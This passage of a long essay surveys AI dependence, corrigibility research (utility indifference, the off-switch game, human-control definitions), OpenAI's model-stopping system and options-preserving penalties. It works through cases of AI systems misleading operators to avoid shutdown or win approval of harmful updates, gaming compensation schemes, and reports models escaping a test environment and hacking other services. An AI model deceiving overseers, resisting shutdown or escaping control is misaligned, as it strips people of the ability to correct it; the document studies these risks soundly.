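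A patient may become strongly attached to a therapist who is working towards ending the treatment. After three months, the patient could be as distressed at the thought of stopping as a user of a clingy AI companion. But the therapist, unlike the companion, helps the patient manage more and more alone, and they agree on when to finish. An evaluator therefore has to measure dependence more than once, because a single measurement could make good therapy look harmful.

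The third case is a tutor who never lets the pupil try alone. The homework is excellent, the pupil enjoys the lessons, and the parents keep paying until he fails the exam. This tutor could have avoided the dependence just by waiting a minute before helping. Liu and colleagues similarly compare AI assistants with a good mentor, who knows when not to help.

But the same help would be fine from an accountant. Most people who hire an accountant want a correct tax return and don't want to learn how to prepare one. The tutor's help is bad because the pupil came to learn. An evaluator who sees only the help can't tell whether a chatbot is acting as a tutor or an accountant, and needs to know what the user wanted.

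### Reliance that people would endorse

One more precise test is whether the user, on reflection, would endorse her reliance on the chatbot if she knew what it had done to her abilities and relationships, and what a chatbot built differently could have offered. She might be delighted never to write another difficult email, but appalled to learn that she could no longer choose a job without help. By this test, relying on the chatbot for emails would be acceptable, but relying on it to choose a job would not.

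Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats reliance as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection, and gives the example of someone who asks for a piece of code and doesn't want a lesson in writing it. It also says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, because the friend adds something to our lives and not because we feel compelled to return. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, instead told models to support users' ties to other people and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Compliance with this guidance is easier to check from a transcript, but the guidance says less about users' skills.

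A stated policy isn't evidence that a model follows it, and ordinary training may work against the policy. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies often train models on the preferences people express after a single conversation, which is when warmth is most appealing. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people try three chatbots, 55 per cent chose to continue with the one that agreed with them, often because they felt it understood them best. A preference formed in a few minutes doesn't show that someone would endorse the chatbot's effect on them over a year.

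A harder problem is that dependence can affect how Ruth reflects on it. She may approve of her reliance because she can no longer imagine managing without it, much as the convert approved of the community that had recruited him by deceit. It would help to ask her before she starts, while she is using the chatbot, and after a few weeks without it. If she approves every time, there is little reason to overrule her, but if she approves only while she is using it, her approval is probably part of the dependence. After a month away, the Facebook users changed their answers in this way and asked for less money to quit.

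None of this works well for Ruth's niece, who had no settled view of her own before she started using the chatbot. Her parents could ask whether she is learning to resolve quarrels without it, roughly as they would ask about a tutor.

### The charge of paternalism

Critics could object that all this is paternalistic. Adults may rely on whatever they like, and plenty of reliance is sensible. Someone who finds writing painful doesn't want a chatbot that offers a writing lesson each time she needs a letter. A lonely man may have good reasons for preferring his AI companion to the walking group it keeps recommending. Companies know little about their users' lives, and a chatbot's warnings against relying on it can be as tiresome as pleas to stay.

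The best reply to the charge of paternalism is that the criterion depends on the user's own judgement. If Ruth would endorse having her letters written for her, the chatbot should write them without comment. Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, and a company that declines to make its chatbot clingy hasn't overridden anything, since users are still free to come back every night.

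This reply works well against design choices that nobody would miss, but less well when a chatbot has to predict what a user would endorse. Its predictions will sometimes be wrong, and will mostly annoy users who knew what they wanted. China's closures show how bad the mistake can be when a rule treats all users alike, since they took companions away both from people desperate to quit and from people who would have endorsed the relationship after any amount of reflection.

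It is usually better for a chatbot to ask than to guess whether Ruth wants answers or help working things out. It could ask once and then do as she says. Suppose she tells it in November that she wants to make her own decisions, then late one night in February asks it to decide about the job. It could remind her of what she said and offer to go through the arguments with her. If she still wants its opinion, it should give one. The reminder is hardly paternalistic, because she set the rule and can change it.

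## Corrigibility: whether operators can stop or correct the system

If the chatbot Ruth uses started telling people to stop taking their medication, she could delete her account, but it would keep advising everyone else until the company retrained it or switched it off. Operators therefore need an exit of their own. An ordinary program is easy to close because it doesn't try to persuade anyone to keep it running. Alignment theorists worry that a sufficiently capable system could predict that its operators might stop it and try to prevent them.

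### Protecting the switch and the people who hold it

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. At a minimum, they ask for four things:

1. The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It repairs safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
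4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

The ban on manipulation protects the people who decide whether to use the shutdown switch, while the other conditions mostly protect the switch itself. Engineers can test the switch by pressing it, but they can't learn from that test whether the system has misled them about when they should use it.

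### Why ordinary goals give a reason to interfere

A system can resist shutdown without fearing death, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system stays switched on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee, which it can't do once it has been switched off.

Suppose a system scores 10 points for finishing its task and nothing if its operators shut it down first. The chance of a shutdown is 50 per cent, so its expected score is 5. It could give up 1 point to write a misleading progress report that guarantees the operators will leave it running, which would raise its expected score to 9. Misleading the operators therefore scores higher, even though nobody programmed the system to value survival or to deceive people.

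In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) imagine a highly capable chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It could steer the conversation so that users never ask it to stop, or it could ignore their request and open a new chat window. The companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited already used a crude form of this steering.

Soares and colleagues think that adding a penalty for deception is a poor fix. The system would still benefit from its operators having false beliefs, so it would have reason to look for ways of misleading them that the programmers' definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

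### Utility indifference

Another approach is to remove the system's reason to interfere. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as a switch that the AI would preserve but would not want to press or to stop others from pressing. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong proposed doing this by compensating the system for being shut down.

In the example above, the system would get 10 points for shutting down on request, the same as for finishing its task. The misleading report would then lower its score from 10 to 9. The compensation has to be exactly right. If it were only 2 points, the system would still gain by avoiding shutdown. If it were 20, the system would gain by getting itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming.

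The value of carrying on also changes as the task goes well or badly, so the compensation has to change with it. If *a* is what the system does before the operators decide, the compensation is

f(a) = E[task score | nobody presses the button, a] − E[shutdown score | someone presses it, a]

where E means the average over what might happen. The system receives its shutdown score plus f(a), so on average it does equally well whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that such a system does shut down when asked, and would not sacrifice any of its task score just to change the chance of being asked.

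They also show that the scheme fails because it gives the system no reason to keep its shutdown working. Until someone presses the button, the system acts as though nobody ever will. If it wrote the software for the machinery on a building site, for example, it would not spend even an extra minute making sure the machines stop when it is shut down.

The system may also have reason to press its own button. Suppose it will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if tails, so its expected score is 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average task score when it is unpressed is 10, and the compensation raises the score after tails to 10 as well. The arm doubles the system's expected score but benefits no one.

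A company that tried this on Ruth's chatbot might have a similar problem. If the company scored each goodbye as highly as the average conversation that continued, the chatbot would gain nothing by trying to keep her from leaving. But it could raise its score by pushing her to leave whenever a conversation was going badly, because then only the good conversations would continue and set the average.

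Later work fixed some of this. Carey and Everitt describe a version called causal indifference, where the system prepares for both outcomes but ignores its influence on which one happens. It then has a reason to make sure that any machines it builds will stop, but still has no reason to tell its operators what they need to know. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer that counteracts the incentive to resist changes, and proves that the layer works in a wide range of settings as long as nothing hostile is strong enough to break it.

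### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to give the system a positive reason to keep its off switch. In the game, a robot aims to benefit a human but is unsure what she wants. It is considering an action whose value to her, U, may be positive or negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

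Suppose she knows whether the action would be good for her and decides accordingly. If U is positive, she lets the robot go ahead and gets U. If U is negative, she switches it off and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). Averaged over the robot's uncertainty, its options are worth:

- acting: E[U]
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to her: E[max(U, 0)]

Since max(U, 0) is never less than U, its average can't be less than E[U]. It is also never less than 0, so its average can't be either. Therefore

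E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is at least as good as the better of the other two options, and strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose an AI system that manages Ruth's chatbot proposes an update. There is a 60 per cent chance that the update is worth +10 to users and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Installing it without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If an engineer can tell which kind of update it is, deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she blocks the harmful one. A system that wanted to benefit users would therefore have good reason to leave the engineer's off switch alone.

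The argument holds only if the robot is uncertain. If it were sure that the update was worth +10, and the engineer mistakenly blocked one good update in ten, deferring would be worth 9 on average and acting would be worth 10, so it would bypass her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different model and also finds that, with a human who is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

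Sometimes a system is right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident system would treat competent engineers like toddlers. Making the system very uncertain is also a poor solution, because it would make the system less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot with other ways of learning what the human wants might disable its off switch, learn what the human wants, and then decide for itself.

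Uncertainty also doesn't help if the system is pursuing the wrong goal. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI built to maximise people's feelings of satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and study the question carefully, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### A working switch that prevents nothing

Now suppose the system talks to the engineer before she decides and persuades her that every update is good. She approves the harmful ones too, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, the same as installing updates without asking. The switch would still stop the system if she pressed it, but she never does.

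| What the system does | Expected value to users |
|---|---|
| Installs the update without asking | −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Defers to an engineer who judges well | 6 |
| Defers to an engineer who always approves | −2 |

Deferring to the engineer is worth less the more often the system fools her. If she approves a harmful update with probability q, deferring is worth 6 − 8q. Fooling her half the time lowers the value from 6 to 2, and if the system fools her more than three quarters of the time, users would be better off without it. An inspector who tested only the switch would get the same result whatever q was. To estimate q, someone would have to give her updates already known to be harmful, without telling her, and measure what fraction she approved.

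The robot in the off-switch game has no reason to persuade her of this, because it aims to benefit people and persuading her would throw away useful information. The danger comes from a system with a different objective, such as maximizing the number of updates it installs. Such a system would gain by getting past the engineer's judgement, and persuading her might be easier than disabling a switch that other engineers check. A system could also learn to persuade people without planning to, because developers who train it on whether people approve its proposals may reward proposals that merely look good.

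This case is a serious problem even for the narrower version of premise 2, which covers only manipulators who need continued cooperation from a target likely to find out and object. The system that manages Ruth's chatbot needs its engineer's cooperation every day. But if the engineer learns about the system's updates mainly from the system itself, it can keep her from discovering the manipulation while leaving her free to exit. Ruth is in the same position if she asks her chatbot whether she should cancel it.

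### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt's definition of human control takes this into account. They call a system "shutdown instructable" if it meets three requirements:

- **Obedience:** if the human asks for a shutdown, the system shuts down, along with any other systems it has created.
- **Vigilance:** the system ensures that the human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting it continue would be worse for her than stopping it.
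- **Caution:** stopping the system would not, on average, leave her worse off than a neutral baseline.

A system that meets all of these can't harm her on average. She lets it continue only when that is at least as good as stopping it, and stopping it does no harm.

Caution deals with operators' dependence on the system. Suppose a hospital hands its drug orders to an AI system and lays off its pharmacists. A year later, it finds that the system's errors will do 10 units of harm, but that switching it off with no pharmacists left would do 50. The hospital is well informed and the switch works, yet it is right to leave the system on. Carey and Everitt describe this as a system avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. A cautious system would have kept the pharmacists' skills up.

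Carey and Everitt contrast this kind of control with a system that shuts down when it should, whether or not anyone asks. Their chatbot could manipulate a user, work out what she really wants and do that, while ignoring what she tells it. This might serve her well as long as it understood her, but if she wanted it to do as she asked, she would have no way to make it. They prove that people keep control when they change their minds only if the system is obedient and ensures that they are vigilant, assuming that the change doesn't make them less vigilant.

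Their definition still allows some manipulation. A system that cured cancer could also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, because a vigilant human would judge that letting it continue was worth it. It could also change the human's moods and preferences if it did enough good to make up for that. Soares and colleagues' conditions would rule out such manipulation.

The definition concerns a system's behavior rather than its intentions, so it can be tested without access to the system's inner workings. But vigilance and caution depend on what is truly good for the human, and Carey and Everitt admit that if we could specify that, we could build a system to pursue it directly. Vigilance also depends on the human, so the same system could be under control when an alert engineer supervises it and out of control when a less alert one does.

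### Separate terms for separate duties

Developers usually train a system on a single score, which lets a gain in one respect make up for a loss in another. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward of the ordinary kind can satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' requirements for a shutdown button across a broad class of settings. Nayebi's alternative has five separate terms, in order of priority:

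1. Deference: the system waits for approval before acting.
2. Access to the switch: it doesn't change the chance that a shutdown would succeed.
3. Truthfulness: every statement it makes is true.
4. Low impact: it avoids actions that permanently remove later options.
5. The task itself.

The weights on these terms are far enough apart that doing better on a lower one can't compensate for failing a higher one. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. If the system lies, the truthfulness term, weighted 4, falls from +1 to −1, which lowers the total score by 2 × 4 = 8 points. If the low-impact term runs from −1 to 0 and the task term from −1 to +1, a lie could gain at most 3 + 2 = 5 points on those two terms. Lying to get a proposal approved therefore never raises the total score.

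Keeping the terms separate also prevents a good result on one from hiding a bad result on another. A system might leave its off switch working but lie constantly, and a test of the switch alone would miss the lies.

But a truthful system can still mislead people, as GPT-4o did in Costello and colleagues' experiment. A system could similarly win approval for a harmful update by describing its benefits correctly and leaving out its side effects. Nayebi proves that a system can be corrigible without benefiting people, or the reverse. The further proof that the five terms do benefit people assumes that the human shuts the system down whenever she should, but selective truths might prevent her from doing so.

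Real systems would also have to learn these terms from data and would get them slightly wrong. Nayebi shows that the chance of a failure stays small if these errors are small enough. But if attackers have altered a system, no general method can determine whether it will ever misbehave, though checking its behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible.

### How corrigible an AI should be

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, uses "corrigibility" more broadly. A corrigible AI in his sense helps people find out whether they built it correctly, keeps them informed about what it is doing, helps them clarify what they want and leaves them in effective control. It would tell the engineer about an update's side effects without waiting for her to ask. This is closer to what the exit test requires than any property of a switch, but it is much harder to measure.

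Christiano also argues that such an AI would tend to become more corrigible over time. An AI that serves people's current preferences should help them repair its remaining flaws if they want to be able to correct it. Developers would then only have to get its initial disposition roughly right.

Other researchers think corrigibility is less stable than this. Max Harms, also an alignment researcher, doubts that training AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences will automatically make it corrigible. Another critic imagines an AI that decides to always help a certain person unless that person tries to hurt somebody else it cares about. The exception looks harmless and may never come up, but the AI is no longer fully corrigible. Neither this story nor the optimistic one proves much by itself.

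Harms's solution is to make corrigibility the AI's only goal. Potham (2025) builds on this by proposing models whose single overriding goal is to empower a designated person to guide and correct them. A model with no other goal would have nothing to protect by resisting correction. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview with Harms, essentially no experiments have followed.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) considers an AI whose goal is to be shut down. If the AI could reach its own off button, it would press it and do nothing worse. Soares and colleagues had objected that it might manipulate people into shutting it down, for instance by threatening to cause harm. Goldstein thinks this problem is not so serious. The objection does show that an AI could manipulate people into shutting it down as well as into keeping it on, so a system that shuts down readily is not necessarily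 honest with its operators.

Some critics think full corrigibility would be undesirable even if it were stable, because a perfectly corrigible AI would obey a dictator or a thief as readily as it would anyone else. Carey and Everitt accept that designers must sometimes limit users' control for this reason. But an AI can let its operators stop it without obeying all their orders. For example, it can refuse to write malware and still let them switch it off. Anthropic's constitution takes roughly this position. It allows Claude to object or decline, but not to resist shutdown through deception or sabotage.

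Shutting down a system that runs an electricity network or has half finished a building could hurt people. Operators therefore need a way to take over its work as well as an off switch.

*Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* defends corrigibility by describing how the first truly dangerous AI would probably get its goals. Developers would train it to predict text, then to answer questions, then to carry out tasks such as programming. It would be surprising if this training produced exactly the right values, and if operators can't correct the system, any mistake in its values becomes permanent. This seems a good reason to insist on corrigibility at least until someone can reliably check an AI's values, and the argument doesn't require operators to be especially wise.

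### Stopping models in practice

In some tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Operators have also lost control of models outside these shutdown tests. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services.

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping its research models, which, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how the system works. Monitoring models read a model's reasoning and actions, and either raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. Control Room marks the job as stopped, and the company's servers reject its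 next request for computing power to run the model. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI hopes to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers reject all such requests until it is working again.

OpenAI can shut down a model running on its own servers without the model's cooperation, so an incorrigible model would stop as quickly as a corrigible one. But a copy that had escaped to somebody else's computers could run without OpenAI's permission.

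A stopping time of thirty-five seconds means little unless we know what the models can do before they stop. It is short for one model writing text, but a thousand copies working in parallel could do almost ten hours of combined work in that time, and a single copy could send an email that nobody can take back.

The 35 seconds also start only once someone or something has decided to stop the job, so in Carey and Everitt's terms, the halt time measures obedience but not vigilance. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, reports that an earlier alert did not lead to the expected stop. If operators take three days to notice a problem, or believe a model that tells them there isn't one, cutting the delay from 35 seconds to zero would hardly matter.

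Automatic triggers can help because they don't depend on a human decision that the model could influence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes keeping research models in isolated environments. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. A similar trigger for manipulation would be much harder to build, because it is harder to tell whether a model has misled an engineer than whether it has reached the internet.

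Microsoft's draft code of conduct, from September 2026, requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft should guide the development of models from 2027. It is too early to know whether training on such a code will work. Testers could check fairly easily whether a model accepts shutdown, but they would need much longer to find out whether it honestly gives operators the information they need to decide when to shut it down.

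A company can also find it hard to withdraw a model that does not resist being shut down, as OpenAI did when users protested against losing GPT-4o. The users' attachment to the model was part of the difficulty, and it could lead them to protest without GPT-4o organising them.

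## Option value and measures of lost alternatives

The ability to withdraw a model is valuable to a company even if it never uses it, because it may later learn that it should. Ruth's ability to cancel her subscription is valuable for the same reason. Economists call this option value, the extra value of keeping alternatives open until more is known. It is another reason designers have a duty to keep exit easy, since people rarely know in advance how an influence will affect them.

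### Waiting to find out

The idea comes from two 1974 papers on environmental planning, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He showed that planners who replace an uncertain benefit with its average will choose the irreversible project too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

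Ruth's job offer works the same way. Suppose she could sell her flat and move for good, with an equal chance that the move is worth 100 or −60 to her. The average value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−60) = 20, compared with 0 for staying. Now suppose she could instead try the job for three months and go home if it went badly, with rent and trouble reducing the value by 10 either way. The trial is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 10 = 40, twice as much as moving for good, although the job is the same.

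Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Applied to Ruth, it is

option value = E[max(move, stay)] − max(E[move], E[stay])

where E is again an average. The first term is what she gets on average if she chooses after finding out how the job suits her, and the second is what she gets if she has to choose now. Here they are 50 and 20, so the option is worth 30, and she should pay for any trial that costs less than that. Option value can't be negative, because someone who chooses later can always do what she would have done now. The same inequality made it worthwhile for the robot in the off-switch game to defer.

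The option is worth nothing if Ruth learns nothing more about the job during the three-month trial, because she would pay 10 for the trial and then face the same gamble. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes this point about environmental decisions, but the point also applies to manipulation. The right to leave a chatbot has little option value for someone who will never find out that it misled her.

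Sometimes people can learn only by going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the example of oil off California, where only an exploratory well can show whether there is enough to be worth extracting. They accept that this strengthens the case for some development. Ruth can't tell from reviews what a companion would do for her, so she has reason to try one, preferably in a way that is easy to stop.

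However, the calculation assumes that she will judge the trial by her current standards. The contented convert would report that his trial had gone very well. If an influence changes what people want, the formula overstates the value of their chance to reconsider.

Option value can also be small compared with other considerations. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back from irreversible choices applies more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

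### What an action puts out of reach

AI researchers have tried to make systems preserve options without telling them which options matter. A robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase, and its designers can't list every object it shouldn't break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed subtracting a penalty from the robot's reward when it makes other situations harder to reach:

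penalty = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

S is the set of all possible states of the world, and |S| is the number of states. The robot's current state is c, and b is a baseline state to compare it with. R(x; s) measures how easily the robot could get from state x to state s, from 1 if it is already there to 0 if it could never get there. The sum Σ runs over every state s, and taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses count. The designers multiply the penalty by a number β, which expresses how much they care about side effects.

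Suppose the world has only four states: the robot is on the left or right of the room, and the vase is whole or broken. For simplicity, count a state as 1 if the robot can reach it and 0 if it can't. The robot starts on the left with the vase whole and can reach all four states. If it walks around the vase, it can still reach all four, so the penalty is 0. If it walks through the vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which the vase is whole, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. With β set at 10, breaking the vase reduces the robot's reward by 5 points, so the robot will prefer any detour that reduces its reward by less.

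With two vases, breaking one gives a penalty of 0.5 and breaking both gives 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the robot could return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty as soon as one vase breaks, so the robot has no incentive to spare the other. The penalty also allows for worthwhile damage. A robot asked for an omelette will break eggs if the omelette is worth more to its designers than the penalty for breaking them.

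### Compared with what?

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in gridworlds, simple simulations where an agent moves between squares. How well the penalty worked depended heavily on the baseline.

The obvious baseline is the starting state. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi couldn't be undone, so a robot penalised for changes from the starting state took the dish off the belt, although this didn't help with its task. A penalty on change can therefore reward an agent for blocking good changes that others are making. A chatbot trained this way would have reason to talk Ruth out of any job in another city, however well it suited her.

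Another baseline is what would have happened if the robot had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot doesn't interfere. But in a second gridworld, the robot earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. It collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so every moment it stayed whole counted as a deviation from the baseline. A chatbot with this baseline might help someone quit smoking and then recommend a cigarette, because the person would have kept smoking without its help.

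The best results came from comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only, and counting delayed effects. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided both mistakes. It also passed a third test, in which taking the shortest route meant pushing a box into a corner from which it could not be moved.

This baseline has its own flaw, because doing nothing can also cause harm. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so an AI driver would get no penalty for a spill that would have happened in the crash anyway. Similarly, if Ruth became distraught whenever her chatbot failed to answer, almost any answer would compare well with silence, including one that made her more dependent.

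### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's ability to achieve goals instead of its ability to reach states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

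Here s is the current state, a is an action and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect from extra goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less. The sum covers all the extra goals. R is the reward for the actual task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and scale(s) is the total the agent could get from the extra goals after doing nothing, which keeps the penalty in proportion.

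The extra goals can be random because different goals often depend on the same things. An agent that protects its ability to pursue some goals therefore tends to protect its ability to pursue others, including the one its designers should have given it. In one test, as few as five random goals prevented a side effect.

The vertical bars in the formula mean that it penalises gains as well as losses. This matters when the agent is about to be switched off, because disabling the switch would count as a gain. In the experiments, a version that penalised only losses disabled its off switch, and the full version didn't.

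The full method achieved the best outcome in all five gridworlds, while relative reachability did so in three. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of baseline and to counting gains as well as losses, and they expect relative reachability to pass all five with the same changes. The successful agent had a perfect model of its small world, and a version that had to learn without one failed the off-switch test.

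Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can discourage an agent from making improvements. Designers also have to choose λ. When Turner and colleagues set it above 1, their agent never reached its goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust λ while the system runs, with a guarantee about how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

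### Whose options?

Both penalties protect the robot's options, which may differ from those of the people around it. If a chatbot could still get Ruth an interview at any time, that outcome would remain reachable for the chatbot even if she could no longer get one herself.

Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's own actions affect what happens next, and researchers can apply it to a person:

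empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is the person's action, S′ is the resulting state, and p(a) is the probability of choosing action a. The mutual information, I(A; S′), is how many bits an observer would learn about the action from seeing the resulting state. The maximum is over every possible p(a). If Ruth has four possible replies to the job offer and each leads to a different outcome, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the replies lead to only two outcomes, it is 1 bit, and if the same thing happens whatever she does, it is 0. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) relates low empowerment to learned helplessness, the psychologist Martin Seligman's term for what can happen to people whose actions seem to make no difference.

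Some researchers have made a person's empowerment the goal of an AI assistant, as in *AvE* (2020), because the assistant can then help without guessing what the person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) acknowledges a risk in this approach. For example, having a child limits where a couple can go on holiday, so an assistant that maximised their options might try to stop them from having one.

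An assistant can also increase one person's options while reducing someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, imagine a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, so that nobody else can plan anything. They generated 400 small gridworlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes out of the user's way. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to work out the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's influence over the next three steps with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander lost influence.

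| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The goal-inferring assistant probably froze the bystander so often because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant's training assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's influence in about half of the layouts where the bystander had been losing influence, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals.

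These rates show that a helpful assistant can harm bystanders without anyone intending it. They are a weaker guide to how much harm it does, because any loss of influence counts, however small. The bystanders also followed fixed rules, whereas the manager's colleagues would complain.

### From rooms to minds

These measures are harder to apply to Ruth's beliefs, because a robot reaches a state by acting, but Ruth can't adopt a belief by deciding to. A belief could count as reachable if she might realistically come across evidence or arguments that would persuade her of it. By this definition, her old belief about her wrist was still reachable after the X-ray, since new evidence could restore it.

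It would be worse if a chatbot persuaded Ruth that her sister lies about everything. Ruth would then treat anything her sister said in her own defence as another lie, and would find it nearly impossible to think well of her again. The chatbot would have changed Ruth's belief and also removed her main way of changing it back.

Counting reachable states still gives strange results. When a child learns to read, every state in which she can't read becomes unreachable. Relative reachability penalises her teacher for this and doesn't count what reading makes possible. Attainable utility preservation would penalise both the losses and the gains. Empowerment handles this better, since a child who can read can bring about more outcomes.

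But empowerment depends only on how many outcomes a person can bring about, not on which ones. Krakovna and colleagues note that if a robot replaced the sushi with a vase, empowerment might not change, although the customer would have no dinner. They suggest giving more weight in relative reachability to the states people value most. Ruth would have to supply those weights herself, and the chatbot may already have influenced them.

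Empowerment also ignores whether a person would ever use an option. Suppose the niece can either ask her chatbot about a quarrel or sort it out herself, with different results. Her empowerment is 1 bit, as high as anyone's in that position, even if handling it alone never occurs to her. Yang and colleagues' effective empowerment is based on how people actually behave, so hers is 0 because she always asks the chatbot. But Ruth would also score 0 if she phoned her sister every Sunday because she liked to, even though she could stop at any time, so effective empowerment can't distinguish being stuck from being content.

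*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) tries to improve on this by measuring people's power with a model of how they behave, including what they know and what they expect others to do. It also combines the power of many people, giving weight to fairness. Such a model could include the fact that the niece never considers acting alone. Someone would still have to decide whether the chatbot imposed that limit on her or it is just part of her character.

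### When everyone can leave but nobody does

Even a good measure of Ruth's own options would miss alternatives that disappear because of what everybody else does, as in the TikTok trap. Suppose ten law firms each earn 10 while they all employ human clerks. A firm that replaces its clerks with AI while the others keep theirs earns 12, so all ten eventually do it, and competition leaves each earning 7. Each firm is free to go back to human clerks, but one that did so alone would earn 5. So none goes back, even though all ten would be better off if they went back together.

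In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that something like this could happen to whole societies. Economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more importantly because these systems need human work and thought. For over a century, about 60 per cent of US output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of output. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and fairly satisfied.

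If AI did most of the work, institutions would have less reason to serve people. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose to firms that didn't, and states funded by taxes on AI profits would have less need to listen to citizens. These effects could reinforce each other, for example if companies used their profits to influence politics. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose their say in how the economy develops. In the worst, they can't afford land, energy or food. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could become effectively irreversible.

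Their account also explains why it might become impossible to go back. People who expect AI to take over a job stop training for it. After a generation, the ten law firms could agree to hire clerks again but find that nobody had trained for the work.

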